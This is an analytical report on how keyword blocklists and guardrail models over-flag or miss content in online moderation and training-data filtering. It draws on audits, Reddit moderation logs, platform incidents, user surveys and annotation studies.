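A handful of websites could produce such a result by repeating nearly the same sentence hundreds of times. The researchers accounted for sentences from the same document when they measured agreement between systems, but their margins of error for the flag rates treat each sentence as independent and may be much too narrow. Counting the distinct websites behind the Central American sentences would probably show whether a few sites produced the result.

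### What the human readers would have kept

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one from a training collection. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrail models flagged. One of the flagged sentences they would have kept praises a film's "blonde baby dyke" and a drag queen apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera.

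The first figure implies a precision of 11.5% for the four filters together, but the true precision is probably higher because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which filters and guardrail models disagreed. The sample therefore had too few sentences that every system flags, which are more likely to be bad.

Two students also can't represent the groups concerned. They agreed on 85% of their decisions, but both kept most sentences, so much of that agreement would occur by chance. Their reasons sometimes conflicted. In the notes, they recommend removing an advertisement for webcam performers because it objectifies sex workers, but keeping one for call girls in Hyderabad because removing it might leave sex workers unrepresented. The students were also weighing the loss of training data, so they might have answered differently about a message being sent to a stranger.

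### Guardrail models agree with the word list

The audit measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which discounts the agreement that two systems would reach by chance:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The Shutterstock list scored 0.25 with Llama Guard and 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard agreed more with this list, which dates from 2012, than with Llama Guard (0.30). The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail model.

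Stranisci and colleagues conclude that guardrail decisions are strongly associated with the words on blocklists. This is true, but it doesn't show that the words themselves cause the decisions. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a category for sexual content. A model whose policy forbade sexual text would often flag the same texts as a list of sexual terms, even if it understood every sentence perfectly. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change only the listed word and see whether the decision changed, as in the slur experiment on Twitch.

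The agreement matters to platforms because a second check is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. If a guardrail model and a word list both tend to flag harmless sentences about trans people, running one after the other will clear fewer of those sentences than their separate error rates suggest.

The guardrail models also flagged sentences that none of the filters had caught. MD-Judge flagged 2,948 of the 257,210 sentences the filters had left unflagged, or about 1.1%, as toxic or unfair. The students would have kept most of what the guardrail models flagged, so these sentences can't simply be counted as the filters' misses. Even this audit therefore gives no estimate of recall for abuse against any group. The Twitch audit by Shukla and colleagues does, because its messages came with labels for hatefulness and target.

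### From web pages to chat messages

Findings about individual words carry over best from web text to live chat. If "married to" matches ordinary biographies on the web, it will match ordinary gossip in a chat. Percentages are harder to carry over, partly because a live chat contains fewer pornographic pages and lists of search terms, and partly because its messages are short.

If a writer uses a listed word at a rate of *q* per word, and the uses are independent, the chance that a text of *n* words contains at least one is:

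*chance of a match = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

Suppose people in one group use a listed word once in every 2,000 words and people in another once in every 10,000. On a 1,400-word page, the chances of a match are 50% and 13%, a ratio of just under 4 to 1. In a 15-word chat message, they are 0.75% and 0.15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. A blocking filter would therefore remove a much smaller share of messages than of pages, but the ratio between the groups could be slightly higher. In real text, listed words tend to occur together, which weakens both effects.

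Live moderation also changes how people write. Regular users of a platform learn which words get messages removed and respell them. The people who wrote the pages in C4 had no reason to do this, because they didn't know the Shutterstock list would be applied to their text. Harmless speakers on a live platform may therefore lose fewer messages than a run over old web pages would predict, though they have to disguise ordinary words to do so.

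A platform could get a more relevant estimate before switching a list on by running it over a month of its own messages without blocking anything. This would take very little computing. Members of the groups the list is most likely to harm could then judge a sample of the matches, reading each one in its original conversation.

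## Moderation logs and documented incidents

Running a blocklist over a collection of text shows what the list matches, but not how often moderators who read the matches disagree with them. Reddit is one of the few large platforms where outsiders can find this out, because some of its communities have invited an account called publicmodlogs to publish their moderation logs.

Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, analysed five years of moderation logs from 24 communities, covering about 4.3 million approvals and removals. They counted an account as a bot if its name contained a string such as "auto" or "bot", and by that measure bots took 44% of the actions. They called a case disputed when two or more moderators, human or automatic, took conflicting actions on the same comment. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions, and in most of them a bot acted first and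 a human acted last.

| First to act | Last to act | Share of disputed cases |
|---|---|---:|
| Bot | Human | 87.0% |
| Human | Human | 7.8% |
| Bot | Bot | 4.5% |
| Human | Bot | 0.7% |

In 93% of the bot-to-human cases, the bot removed the comment and a human approved it directly afterwards. Bots that acted first in a dispute removed the comment 95% of the time, compared with 31% for humans who acted first.

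### Word matches that moderators reversed

Alipour and colleagues read some of the disputed comments and found that many of the bots' removals were simple keyword matches. Automoderator removed a comment that described some people as "too entrenched in education" and logged the reason as "Transgender Topic ban; Matched: 'tren'". Whoever wrote the rule may have been trying to catch respellings of "trans".

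Whole-word matching would have left that comment up, but the rule would still have removed harmless comments by trans members about their own lives, because it banned a topic rather than an insult.

Another comment began "fellow europoor here" and joked about keeping some body fat until spring. "Europoor" is a jibe at Europeans for having less money than Americans, and the community's racism filter included it. The commenter was using the word to mock themselves, much as people use a reclaimed slur.

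In political communities, Automoderator removed comments for words such as "idiot" and "insane", including one from a user who was "scrolling comments like an idiot". Moderators rarely reversed these removals, so a low reversal rate can mean that a list is accurate, a community is strict, or nobody is reviewing the removals.

### From reversals to error rates

The published counts put a rough upper limit on how many bot removals moderators reversed, though none of these percentages is the share of bot removals that were wrong. The disputed cases contained 578,251 actions, and each dispute takes at least two, so there were at most about 289,000 cases. If a bot acted first and a human second in 87% of them, and 93% of those were removals that the human reversed, moderators reversed at most about 235,000 bot removals. That is no more than an eighth of the roughly 1.9 million actions the bots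 took.

The bots' real error rate could be higher than that, because moderators can only reverse the wrong removals they notice, or lower, because a reversal doesn't always correct an error. In a community that uses Automoderator to hold comments for review, approving a comment is the normal way to release it. According to one bot notice in the logs, a community was "spam filtering all comments by default" in response to unpredictable interventions by Reddit's own staff. Every harmless comment there would need human approval, whatever words it contained.

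Two of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. One is that 46% of the disputed material involved a bot, but the table above implies at least 92%. The 46% is a share of actions and the 92% a share of cases, so both could be true only if disputes among humans alone averaged more than 27 actions each, which is hard to believe. If the 46% is right, the upper limit on reversals falls from an eighth of the bots' actions to about 7%.

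The bots remove comments for word matches, but also for formatting, the number of user reports or the age of the author's account. Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments have an interpretable reason attached, so the logs can't show how many of the reversals began with a word match.

Alipour and colleagues discarded all logs from after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, in case it had changed how people moderated. The communities had all volunteered to publish their logs, and many were political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism.

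The study also doesn't compare groups. Reddit's logs don't record whether a commenter is gay, Black or Muslim. Researchers could still compare how often moderators reverse removals triggered by identity terms with how often they reverse those triggered by ordinary swear words. That would come much closer to measuring over-flagging than anything Reddit or its communities now publish.

Many of the disputes involving bots do not seem to have been hard to settle. Alipour and colleagues trained a model to predict the final decision using only the text of a comment. Its predictions were better for these disputes than for undisputed decisions by humans, and worst for disputes among humans.

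Even so, six language models that received the community's rules along with each comment did poorly. In disputes involving a bot, their macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for approvals and for removals) was between 0.56 and 0.60, while random guessing would score about 0.5. These models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. But the models were not given the rest of the thread or the author's history, which a moderator can check.

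### A mosque on a list of terrorist names

Logs rarely show how a bad entry got onto a list. The best evidence comes from incidents that a company later investigated or admitted.

On 7 May 2021, Israeli police entered the al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam, during prayers. Clashes followed and escalated to rocket attacks by 10 May. On 11 May, users reported that Meta was hiding the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results while Palestinians were using it to describe what was happening at the mosque.

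BSR, a consultancy that Meta hired after the Oversight Board called for an independent examination of its moderation in Arabic and Hebrew, identified the cause in a 2022 review. A worker in Meta's outsourced operations had been copying from an updated US Treasury list of terms that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. The worker added #AlAqsa, the part of the group's name that it shares with the mosque, to Meta's list of blocked hashtags.

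BSR found no sign that anyone at Meta had meant to harm Palestinians, but it did find that governments' lists of terrorist organizations focus disproportionately on groups and people who identify as Muslim. A platform that builds a blocklist from these lists will therefore make most of its copying errors with Arabic and Muslim names. More careful copying would reduce the number of errors, but they would still mostly affect the same people.

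Meta explained the error publicly on 12 May. BSR recommended that Meta's own employees approve any keyword that a contractor wants to add, and that Meta check the quality of new entries. In *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact*, Sissons (2022) wrote on Meta's behalf that the block "never should have happened" and that expert teams now vet and approve these keywords.

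The hashtag accounts for only a small part of what BSR found, and correcting the blocklist would not have solved two other problems. Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, which BSR suggested may have been because its classifiers were less accurate for Palestinian Arabic and its reviewers didn't know the dialect. Meta also missed more rule-breaking content in Hebrew, largely because it had no working Hebrew classifier.

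### Chairs, split peas and a slur

In Myanmar, "kalar" traditionally refers to people of Indian origin, but Buddhist nationalists also use it as a slur against Muslims, especially the persecuted Rohingya minority. In May 2017, dozens of Facebook users reported temporary bans after posting the word, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Facebook 'ban' of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry*.

The characters of the Burmese slur *kalar* also appear in the words for "chair" (*kalar htaing*), "split pea" (*kalar pae*), "camel" and "curtain". Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word 'Kalar' in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) shows some of the posts that Facebook removed. In one, a user testing the system wrote about sitting on a chair and eating split pea curry while watching an Indian film. Another post asked whether a doctor cures people, a question that also resembles the slur in Burmese.

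Facebook also removed posts by people who opposed the slur or were only discussing it. It removed a post in which the writer Aung Kaung Myat told friends about the ban, then stopped him from posting, liking or sharing anything for 24 hours.

Facebook never confirmed that it was using a word list. Allan (2017), writing for the company in *Hard Questions*, said it removed "kalar" only when people used it to attack a person or group. He admitted "trouble enforcing this policy correctly", blamed the difficulty of understanding context, and wrote that Facebook had since got it right.

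The use of a list is therefore inferred, but the inference is strong. A reviewer who reads Burmese would be unlikely to mistake a word for furniture for an insult, but substring matching makes this mistake. Whole-word matching, the usual remedy, is also harder in Burmese because writers don't always put spaces between words. A filter that relies on spaces, like Discord's, would often fail to find where "kalar" begins and ends.

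An allowlist containing "chair" and "split pea" would have prevented the most absurd removals. One user, Zin Win Htet, proposed something similar but otherwise welcomed the filter because it would hold back nationalists who were spreading hatred. His support is understandable, since later that year Myanmar's military committed atrocities against the Rohingya after a long campaign of online hate. But an allowlist wouldn't have restored posts by people arguing against the slur, who had to write the word itself.

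Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes a similar mistake that Facebook made in English in 2021. In January, Facebook deleted posts that mentioned Plymouth Hoe, a landmark in Devon, England, apparently because it mistook "hoe" for an insult to women. It apologized and promised to correct the error. Later that year, a member of a gardening group in New York State called a "push pull hoe" an indispensable weeding tool, and Facebook told the member that the comment broke its rules on bullying and harassment. Facebook apologized again and added human moderators to check automatic decisions about such words, which in effect turned a blocking filter into a gating filter.

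In Myanmar, by contrast, one user complained that Facebook made no attempt to restore posts it had wrongly deleted, even after discovering its mistakes. A single complaint from four years earlier doesn't prove that Facebook treats English speakers better. But someone at the company usually has to hear about an error before it is corrected, and Plymouth's complaints reached the press in English, the company's main working language.

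### Hatred that the slur filter could not catch

Removing "kalar" more accurately would still leave much of the hatred against the Rohingya online. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) followed 232 hateful Facebook posts found between August 2025 and July 2026, 57% of which targeted the Rohingya. After a month, 132 had disappeared. The group reported the remaining 100 and appealed when Facebook rejected its reports, but 84 posts, 36% of the original total, were still visible at the end.

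Three-quarters of the posts contained slurs or mocked people's identity, and 61% accused a whole community of being criminals, terrorists or a security threat, which people can do without using a slur. The group recommends judging whole posts in context instead of relying on keywords.

These figures probably understate the problem, because the researchers found many of the posts by searching for keywords, which would tend to miss hateful posts written in ordinary language. The report doesn't break down the removals by target, so the figures can't show that Facebook protects the Rohingya less well than other groups. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a deleted post had been removed by Facebook or by its author.

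### Words that keep bad company

In November 2017, Twitter's photo, video and news searches for "bisexual" and "gay" stopped returning results. After LGBTQ users complained, Twitter responded with an unusually detailed account of its keyword list.

Twitter's list contained terms that "frequently appear alongside adult content", according to the company's statement in TheWrap's *Twitter Apologizes for Glitch Barring Search of 'Bisexual,' Promises Imminent Fix*. Twitter knew that many of the terms were not explicit and meant to use a match as one signal among several, but its search software marked posts as sensitive based on their text alone. Engadget's *Twitter explains why it blocked LGBT-related searches* (2017) reports that this hid every post containing certain terms, and users saw a message that no content was available.

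Twitter described two failures in its statement. A software error made a weak signal decisive, and the list, which Twitter called "out of date" and unmaintained, included terms that people mostly use in harmless contexts. Word scores learned from past removals, like those of Pavlopoulos and colleagues, can have the same problems as the list. Twitter audited the list, removed the unsuitable terms, and said it would correct the search software within 24 hours.

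Instagram made a similar mistake seven years later. In January 2025, User Mag's *Instagram blocked teens from searching LGBTQ-related content for months* reported that the app was hiding posts with #gay, #lesbian, #trans, #bisexualpride and dozens of other hashtags from anyone using its sensitive content filter, which is on by default for teenagers. Teenagers who searched for these terms saw a blank page and a prompt to read about Instagram's restrictions on sexually explicit material.

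Meta lifted the restrictions after User Mag asked about them, and said it had "mistakenly restricted" the search terms and hashtags. This wording suggests that Meta used a list of terms, but the company didn't explain how they got onto it and was still trying to determine when the error began. Some LGBTQ teenagers and creators had posted warnings earlier, but their posts attracted little attention. Several teenagers told User Mag that they hadn't known about the restrictions, only that they had struggled to find other young LGBTQ people on Instagram. People who don't know about a restriction are unlikely to complain about it, so complaints would have given Meta little warning.

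### Missing entries in Google's advertising list

Most known incidents involve words that a list should not have contained. Missing words are not necessarily rare, but they are harder to identify. Users who read abuse can't tell whether the list lacked a word, a classifier failed or a moderator approved the message, whereas users whose posts vanish have a specific event to complain about and may even get a notice.

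Two investigations of Google by The Markup, a news outlet that covers technology companies, are an exception because the journalists tested for both errors. Advertisers can search Google's advertising portal for YouTube videos on which to place their ads, but Google blocks some search phrases. The Markup's *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021) reported that Google blocked "Black Lives Matter" and "Black power" but offered more than 100 million videos and channels for "White power".

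To confirm that Google had blocked these phrases and didn't just lack matching videos, the journalists entered strings of nonsense letters and phrases they knew Google had banned. The portal's code responded differently to the two, and "Black Lives Matter" produced the same response as profanity. They also compared phrases that differed in a single word, a stronger test than the one German journalists had used on TikTok. Google blocked "Muslim fashion" but allowed "Christian fashion" and "Jewish fashion".

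The Markup reported in *How We Discovered Google's Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements* (2021) that more than two-thirds of the hate phrases its journalists tested brought up videos. Google allowed searches for "White sharia" and "civilization jihad", both of which The Markup classed as anti-Muslim hate terms. The journalists found ways around the blocks on all but three of the phrases. They also found that "Whitepill" still worked as a single word after Google had blocked it as two.

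In this case, if the blocklist misses a term, advertising money could reach the people who made the videos. The omission doesn't directly expose anyone to abuse, since the videos are on YouTube whether or not advertisers can search for them. Input's *YouTube will no longer let ads target terms like 'white power'* reported Google's response that other checks had stopped any ads from running from searches for the hate terms.

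If Google was right, later checks made up for terms missing from the blocklist, but they couldn't help when a term was wrongly blocked, because an advertiser who searched for "Black Lives Matter" never saw the videos. The block hid a rapper's music video, a fitness instructor's fundraiser, ordinary news coverage and some videos that attacked the movement. Creators could still earn money when advertisers found their videos in other ways, and The Markup didn't measure how much income anyone lost.

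Google's advertising policy could justify some of the blocks. It bars advertisers from targeting people by identity or belief, partly because such targeting could be used to stigmatize them. That is a sensible reason to block "Muslim parenting", but it applies equally to "Christian parenting", which Google allowed.

Four advocacy groups suggested the 62 social and racial justice terms on The Markup's list. Google was blocking about a third of them at the start of the investigation and more than 80% by the end, after it added terms such as "Black excellence" and "antiracism". It also blocked "White power" and the other hate terms that The Markup had compared with the social justice terms. Google had blocked "fashion", "parenting" and "diet" in combination with "Christian", "Jewish" and "Buddhist" as well as "Muslim", so it now treated the religions equally.

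Google also changed the portal so that a newly blocked phrase produced the same response as gibberish. Outsiders can no longer use the journalists' method to tell which phrases are on the list.

### Suspensions without a known cause

When a platform seems to turn against one group, the cause may be a word list or another system. In July 2021 Ziggi Tyler, a Black creator on TikTok, filmed himself editing his profile on the site where brands look for creators to hire. Revolt's *Black TikTok user calls out platform for flagging Black Lives Matter posts* (2021) reported that TikTok flagged "Black people" and "Black success" as inappropriate but accepted "neo-Nazi".

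A list that contained "Black" but not "neo-Nazi" would produce this behavior, as would a classifier that had learned to associate "Black" with abuse. According to Towson University, TikTok blamed an error in its hate speech detection system, and either cause would fit that description.

The cause of a recent wave of suspensions on Instagram is even less clear, since nobody has identified a word that the suspended accounts had in common. Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem*, published on 26 November 2026, reports that Instagram had suspended more than fifty LGBTQ+ accounts in a week, including businesses and advocacy organizations, though they had apparently broken no rules. The count comes from the advocacy group Repro Uncensored. There is no figure for a normal week or for comparable accounts run by straight people, so the size of the increase is unknown.

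A word list could still have contributed. BSR found that wrongful removals in May 2021 left users with false strikes, which limited how many people saw their posts. If a word list wrongly matched enough of someone's posts, the resulting strikes might also make them lose their account.

Some of the people affected suspect a different cause. Index on Censorship describes a queer cabaret whose performer Violette ends each show by telling the audience that the performers' Instagram accounts keep getting suspended and that many of them are "systematically reported". Meta's greater reliance on user reports since January 2025 may have made organized reporting more effective. (The cabaret is called Purple Slut, so a word filter isn't out of the question either.)

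Outsiders could test the word-list explanation by posting the suspended accounts' captions from new accounts that nobody has a reason to report. If those posts stayed up, a list would be an unlikely cause. Only Meta could test the mass-reporting explanation, because only it has the records showing whether a burst of reports came before each suspension. Removing words from a list would not help a performer whose opponents report her every week.

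## What affected people report and how communities judge the words

People rarely find out which system removed their posts. Surveys and interviews record who reports losing posts, what the posts were about, and what people do afterwards, but they can't identify the system either.

### Who reports losing posts

For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed 909 American adults in autumn 2020, deliberately recruiting many transgender people, ethnic and sexual minorities, and conservatives. They asked participants whether, in the past year, a social media site had taken down any of their content or their whole account for reasons they disagreed with.

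| Respondents | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Politically moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Everyone | 29% | 12% |

Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to have lost an account (16% versus 10%), but the difference in lost content was too small to rule out chance.

These figures count people, not posts, so they depend on how much each person posts. Suppose someone who posts an average amount has a 26% chance of losing at least one post in a year. Someone who posts twice as much, with the same risk per post, has a 45% chance (1 − 0.74²), close to the figure for transgender respondents. The researchers adjusted for age, income, education and politics, but not for how much people posted, so the survey can't show that a site is more likely to remove any given post by a trans person.

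In a second survey, 207 conservative, trans or Black people described what sites had removed. Of the 70 conservatives, 14 had posted claims that were clearly false, 13 had posted about Covid-19, and ten had posted adult material that broke the site's rules. One had written about hating LGBT people. Of the 66 trans respondents, 14 had lost material that a site treated as adult although it seemed to follow the rules. Another ten had lost criticism of a dominant group, such as "Men are trash", which one person wrote about being sexually assaulted. Eleven of the 100 Black respondents had lost posts about racism or racial justice.

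Haimson and colleagues concluded that sites mostly enforced their rules correctly against conservatives, whereas trans and Black users mostly lost posts that followed the rules or fell into a gray area. The researchers had to rely on users' own descriptions of the posts, and they disclosed that everyone on their team was politically liberal. But the contrast probably doesn't depend on the researchers' politics, because several conservatives described material that plainly broke the rules.

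Few of these reports suggest that a word list caused the removal. Only 11 of the 207 people had lost posts over swearing or similar language, and only three over slurs they had applied to themselves. Many of the trans respondents had lost pictures, including one person's pictures of their cats. The most likely keyword errors are posts such as one about being gay, which Tumblr removed as adult content, and one about anti-racism, whose author blamed the phrase "white people", though a classifier could also have made either mistake.

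### Words that people avoid

Many users now change their wording to avoid moderation, writing "seggs" for "sex" or "unalived" for "killed". The anthropologist Kendra Calhoun calls this "linguistic self-censorship". She argues in the Illinois News Bureau's *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* that TikTok's moderation most affects already marginalized people.

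Moderation logs don't show this burden because they don't include messages that people decided not to write. In the earlier example, group A lost 3,800 harmless messages because of one listed word. If its members learned to avoid or respell the word in 3,000 of those messages, the false positive rate would fall from 3.8% to 0.8%. The platform would seem to have improved its filter, although only the members' wording had changed.

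Rewording can also make a message harder to understand. BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) reports that Alex Pearlman, a comedian with millions of followers, started calling the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein "the Island Man" after TikTok took down several of Pearlman's videos about him in a single day and rejected the appeals. Pearlman knew that much of his audience wouldn't know whom he meant.

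TikTok didn't tell Pearlman which sentence had broken a rule. The same videos stayed up on Instagram and YouTube, so the cause was probably something specific to TikTok. Pearlman couldn't tell whether it was a blocklist containing "Epstein", a classifier, a burst of user reports or a moderator's judgment.

The companies say users are mistaken. YouTube told the BBC that it "does not have a list of banned or restricted words", and Meta and TikTok said it is a myth that they bury posts for using forbidden words. Those denials can't apply to all of Meta's and TikTok's moderation, since Meta has publicly described its slur lists and TikTok admitted in 2022 that it filtered comments automatically.

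But users sometimes avoid words that nobody has banned. In August 2025, thousands of people posted about a nonexistent music festival in Los Angeles as code for the protests against immigration raids, because they believed the platforms were hiding videos of the protests. According to the linguist Adam Aleksic, there was no evidence of this. Viewers enjoyed being in on the code, so the "music festival" videos did better than ordinary videos of the protests, and their success convinced people that the censorship was real.

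Luck alone can create the same belief. Suppose no list exists and 30% of videos do badly for ordinary reasons. If 100 creators each post a video containing the word "lesbian", about 30 of the videos will do badly. If those 30 creators respell the word in their next video, about 21 of them will see it do well and seem to have proof that the respelling worked. The other 70 have no reason to try the respelling, so they won't discover that it makes no difference.

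Outsiders can get better evidence by testing the system directly. Tracking Exposed, a small European collective, combined data from volunteers' browsers with automated tests to find out what platforms promote and demote, according to EFF, a US digital rights group.

Users also have to guess less if a filter shows them what it blocked. Roblox, a gaming platform, replaces blocked chat text with hash marks. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) gives examples of users who saw the marks and then tried different spellings of swear words and sexual remarks. The marks would help an innocent user find the problem word, but in these examples they helped people get around the filter.

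People with harmful aims use the same tricks on other platforms. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) notes that people who promote eating disorders write "th!nsp0" for "thinspo", short for "thin inspiration". When platforms ban such spellings, some switch to hashtags like #edsheeran, which a platform can't block without also hiding posts by the singer's fans. Sex educators and other harmless users have to keep changing their spellings too. Daniel Klug, who studies these codes, says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok soon detects a spelling like "B00BS", and people then move on to new codes, images or gestures.

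### Lists that people keep for themselves

Some people who complain that platforms filter too much also run their own word filters, because platforms leave so much abuse in place. Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Ignorance is not Bliss*, interviewed 23 disabled social media users, 14 of them content creators, and then discussed possible new tools with them in small groups. Sixteen had received short slurs, 18 comments equating disability with inability, and 13 accusations of faking their disability. A word list can catch the slurs, but the other two kinds of comment may contain only ordinary words.

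Most of the 23 had never used a word filter, and most who had were creators. Some had blocked the r-word, an insult based on "retarded". One had blocked "faker", along with her personal details in case somebody tried to publish them. She said she was "constantly updating" her list with new variations of ableist phrases.

The filters also missed some unwanted comments and hid some acceptable words. One woman added the words of a comment that a pornographic account kept posting to her filter, but the comments kept coming. A man who used a ready-made filter on Twitch found that it hid words he didn't consider offensive. Another woman blocked "herbal" because spammers kept offering herbal cures under her posts about chronic illness, but she worried about losing genuine comments about herbal tea.

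With a personal list, the person who chooses a word also lives with the result. The woman who blocked "herbal" could decide that avoiding the fake cures was worth losing a few comments about tea, whereas a platform that blocked the word would be deciding for herbalists too. But targets of abuse have to keep a personal list up to date themselves, and it hides comments only from them, so other people can still read the abuse and join in.

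Several participants didn't want abuse hidden from them. Some needed to see death threats for their safety, and some creators wanted to know what people were saying about them on their own pages. Most preferred a warning they could click through. Participants also suggested ways to correct a filter, including a button to undo its decisions and an exemption for chosen accounts. One wanted to exempt a friend who calls herself a "cripple". Such an exemption depends on who is speaking, which a word list alone can't take into account.

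Participants also disagreed about which words were offensive. One called "impaired" a "very disgusting word" in the disability community, but said that quite a few of her friends identify as hearing impaired and that she was afraid a filter would silence them.

### Three hundred posts and three slurs

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, measured how much members of a group disagree about slurs against it. They chose 300 posts, 100 for each of three words: the N-word, a homophobic slur that they call the f-word, and the b-word, an insult to women. Six Black people judged the posts with the N-word, six LGBTQIA+ people judged those with the f-word, and nine women judged those with the b-word. (One passage in the paper swaps the numbers for the f-word and the b-word.)

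For each post, the annotators said whether the use was derogatory and whether they would want a moderation system to report it as hate speech. They answered the second question twice, first assuming the author belonged to the group and then assuming the author didn't. The researchers measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*. Like Cohen's kappa, it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but it can handle more than two judges. Researchers generally regard 0.80 as high.

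| Question | N-word | f-word | b-word |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Is this use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Report it, if the author belongs to the group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it, if the author does not? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

If half of the answers were "yes", an alpha of 0.17 would mean that two randomly chosen annotators disagreed on about 42% of the posts, compared with about 50% if they had answered by tossing coins.

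The alpha of −0.06 is harder to interpret, because alpha can be close to zero even when people mostly agree. If each annotator independently wanted to report 90% of the posts, any two would give the same answer 82% of the time, but alpha would be about zero because chance alone would produce that much agreement. The low figure may therefore reflect a near-consensus that outsiders shouldn't use the N-word. Both annotators interviewed about the word held that view.

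Some of the disagreement arose because the annotators saw only the text of each post, without its context. Two annotators gave opposite labels to a tweet saying that women "want a lemonade moment so bad" because only one connected it with Beyoncé, who made an album called *Lemonade*. Moderators and filters often have only the text too. Reviewers who follow Meta's rule of removing slurs in unclear contexts would therefore take down many posts that some members of the group consider harmless.

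The annotators aren't a representative sample of their communities. The researchers recruited them through organizations for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and gave them no training. They also picked posts that a classifier had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic, so the sample doesn't reflect how people ordinarily use the words. Still, one might expect people who share a profession to agree more than the wider community does.

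### How far a toxicity score is from members' views

Chance and colleagues then compared the annotators' answers with scores from Perspective API, a Google tool that rates text from 0 to 1 for qualities such as "identity attack". For each post, they calculated the gap between the score and the share of annotators who would report it. If Perspective gave a post 0.9 and one annotator in six would report it, the gap would be 0.73. The table shows the average gaps.

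| Assumed author | N-word | f-word | b-word |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Member of the group | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Outsider | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Perspective gives a post the same score whoever wrote it. For the N-word, its scores were close to what the annotators wanted for outsiders, with a gap of 0.14, but far from what they wanted for Black authors. The 0.14 gap may be as small as this test could detect. With only six annotators, even a score that exactly matched the whole community's opinion would differ from the annotators' combined judgment by about 0.16 on average for posts that divided the community evenly.

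No post containing the N-word scored below 0.40 on Perspective, a classifier. A platform that removed everything above 0.40 would therefore treat the word almost exactly as a blocklist does. One high-scoring post only expressed surprise that somebody had "DOUBLED DOWN".

For the f-word, Perspective matched neither set of answers. One of its largest errors was on a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, which used the word in its British slang sense, and a word list would make the same mistake.

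### Asking "the community" to approve a list

A platform that wanted to ask the people a slur targets whether to block it would first have to decide whom to ask. One trans interviewee in the study doesn't reclaim the f-word and sees it as a word gay men have reclaimed. A vote among LGBTQ people would therefore mix the views of people who consider the word their own with those of people who don't. Interviewees also said that the b-word is more clearly an attack on women in some countries than in the United States, so a panel of American women might approve uses that women elsewhere would want removed.

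Panel size matters too. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliable the average opinion of *k* members is, meaning how closely it would track the average of another panel chosen in the same way:

*reliability = k × alpha ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × alpha]*

With an alpha of 0.17, a panel of six has a reliability of only 0.55, and reaching 0.80 would take about 20 people. A larger panel would measure the community's disagreement more accurately but not resolve it. If 60% of a community wants a post removed and 40% wants it left up, the platform still has to overrule one side.

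Whether to list a word depends on who uses it, even when people have clear judgments about individual posts. Suppose that members of a group would report 30% of the posts containing a slur when the author is one of them and 80% when the author is an outsider. They would then want 35% of those posts reported on a channel where members write 90% of them, and 75% on a channel where outsiders write 90%. If the platform blocked the word wherever most of its uses deserved reporting, members would want it blocked only on the second channel, although their opinions are the same in both cases.

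A site-wide list can't allow a word in some posts and block it in others. Software that guessed each author's identity could in principle tell the posts apart, but Chance and colleagues oppose this because it would support surveillance. Separate lists for each channel would suit these opinions better, although members who hate the word would still have to read it on a channel that allows it or use their own filter.

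## Combining lists with other systems or replacing them

A second system that reads the whole message could correct some of a blocklist's mistakes, and a good enough one could make the list unnecessary. Researchers have tested parts of both ideas, though often for purposes other than moderation.

### Rejecting matches or checking them

The most direct comparison comes from outside hate speech research. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training text to produce language models with little knowledge of biological weapons. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on risky areas of biology, then dropped terms that were just as common in ordinary biology, which left 6,178. A document matched if it contained at least two of these terms.

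In one arrangement, researchers rejected every document that matched the list, as a blocking filter does. In another, they sent the matches to a classifier and kept the documents it cleared, which makes the list a gating filter. They then trained a model from scratch on each version of the text. On the tests of the targeted knowledge, guessing would score 25%, and lower scores are better.

| Training text | Targeted knowledge | General ability |
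|---|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| All matches rejected | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Matches sent to the classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |

If random guessing counts as no knowledge, rejecting every match eliminated 67% of the targeted knowledge, and checking the matches with a classifier eliminated 62%. The check therefore made the filter only slightly less effective. It's less clear how much general ability the check saved. More than half of its 1.8-point advantage comes from a single test, predicting the last word of a passage. Each arrangement was also tested on only one model, so a difference of a point or two could be luck.

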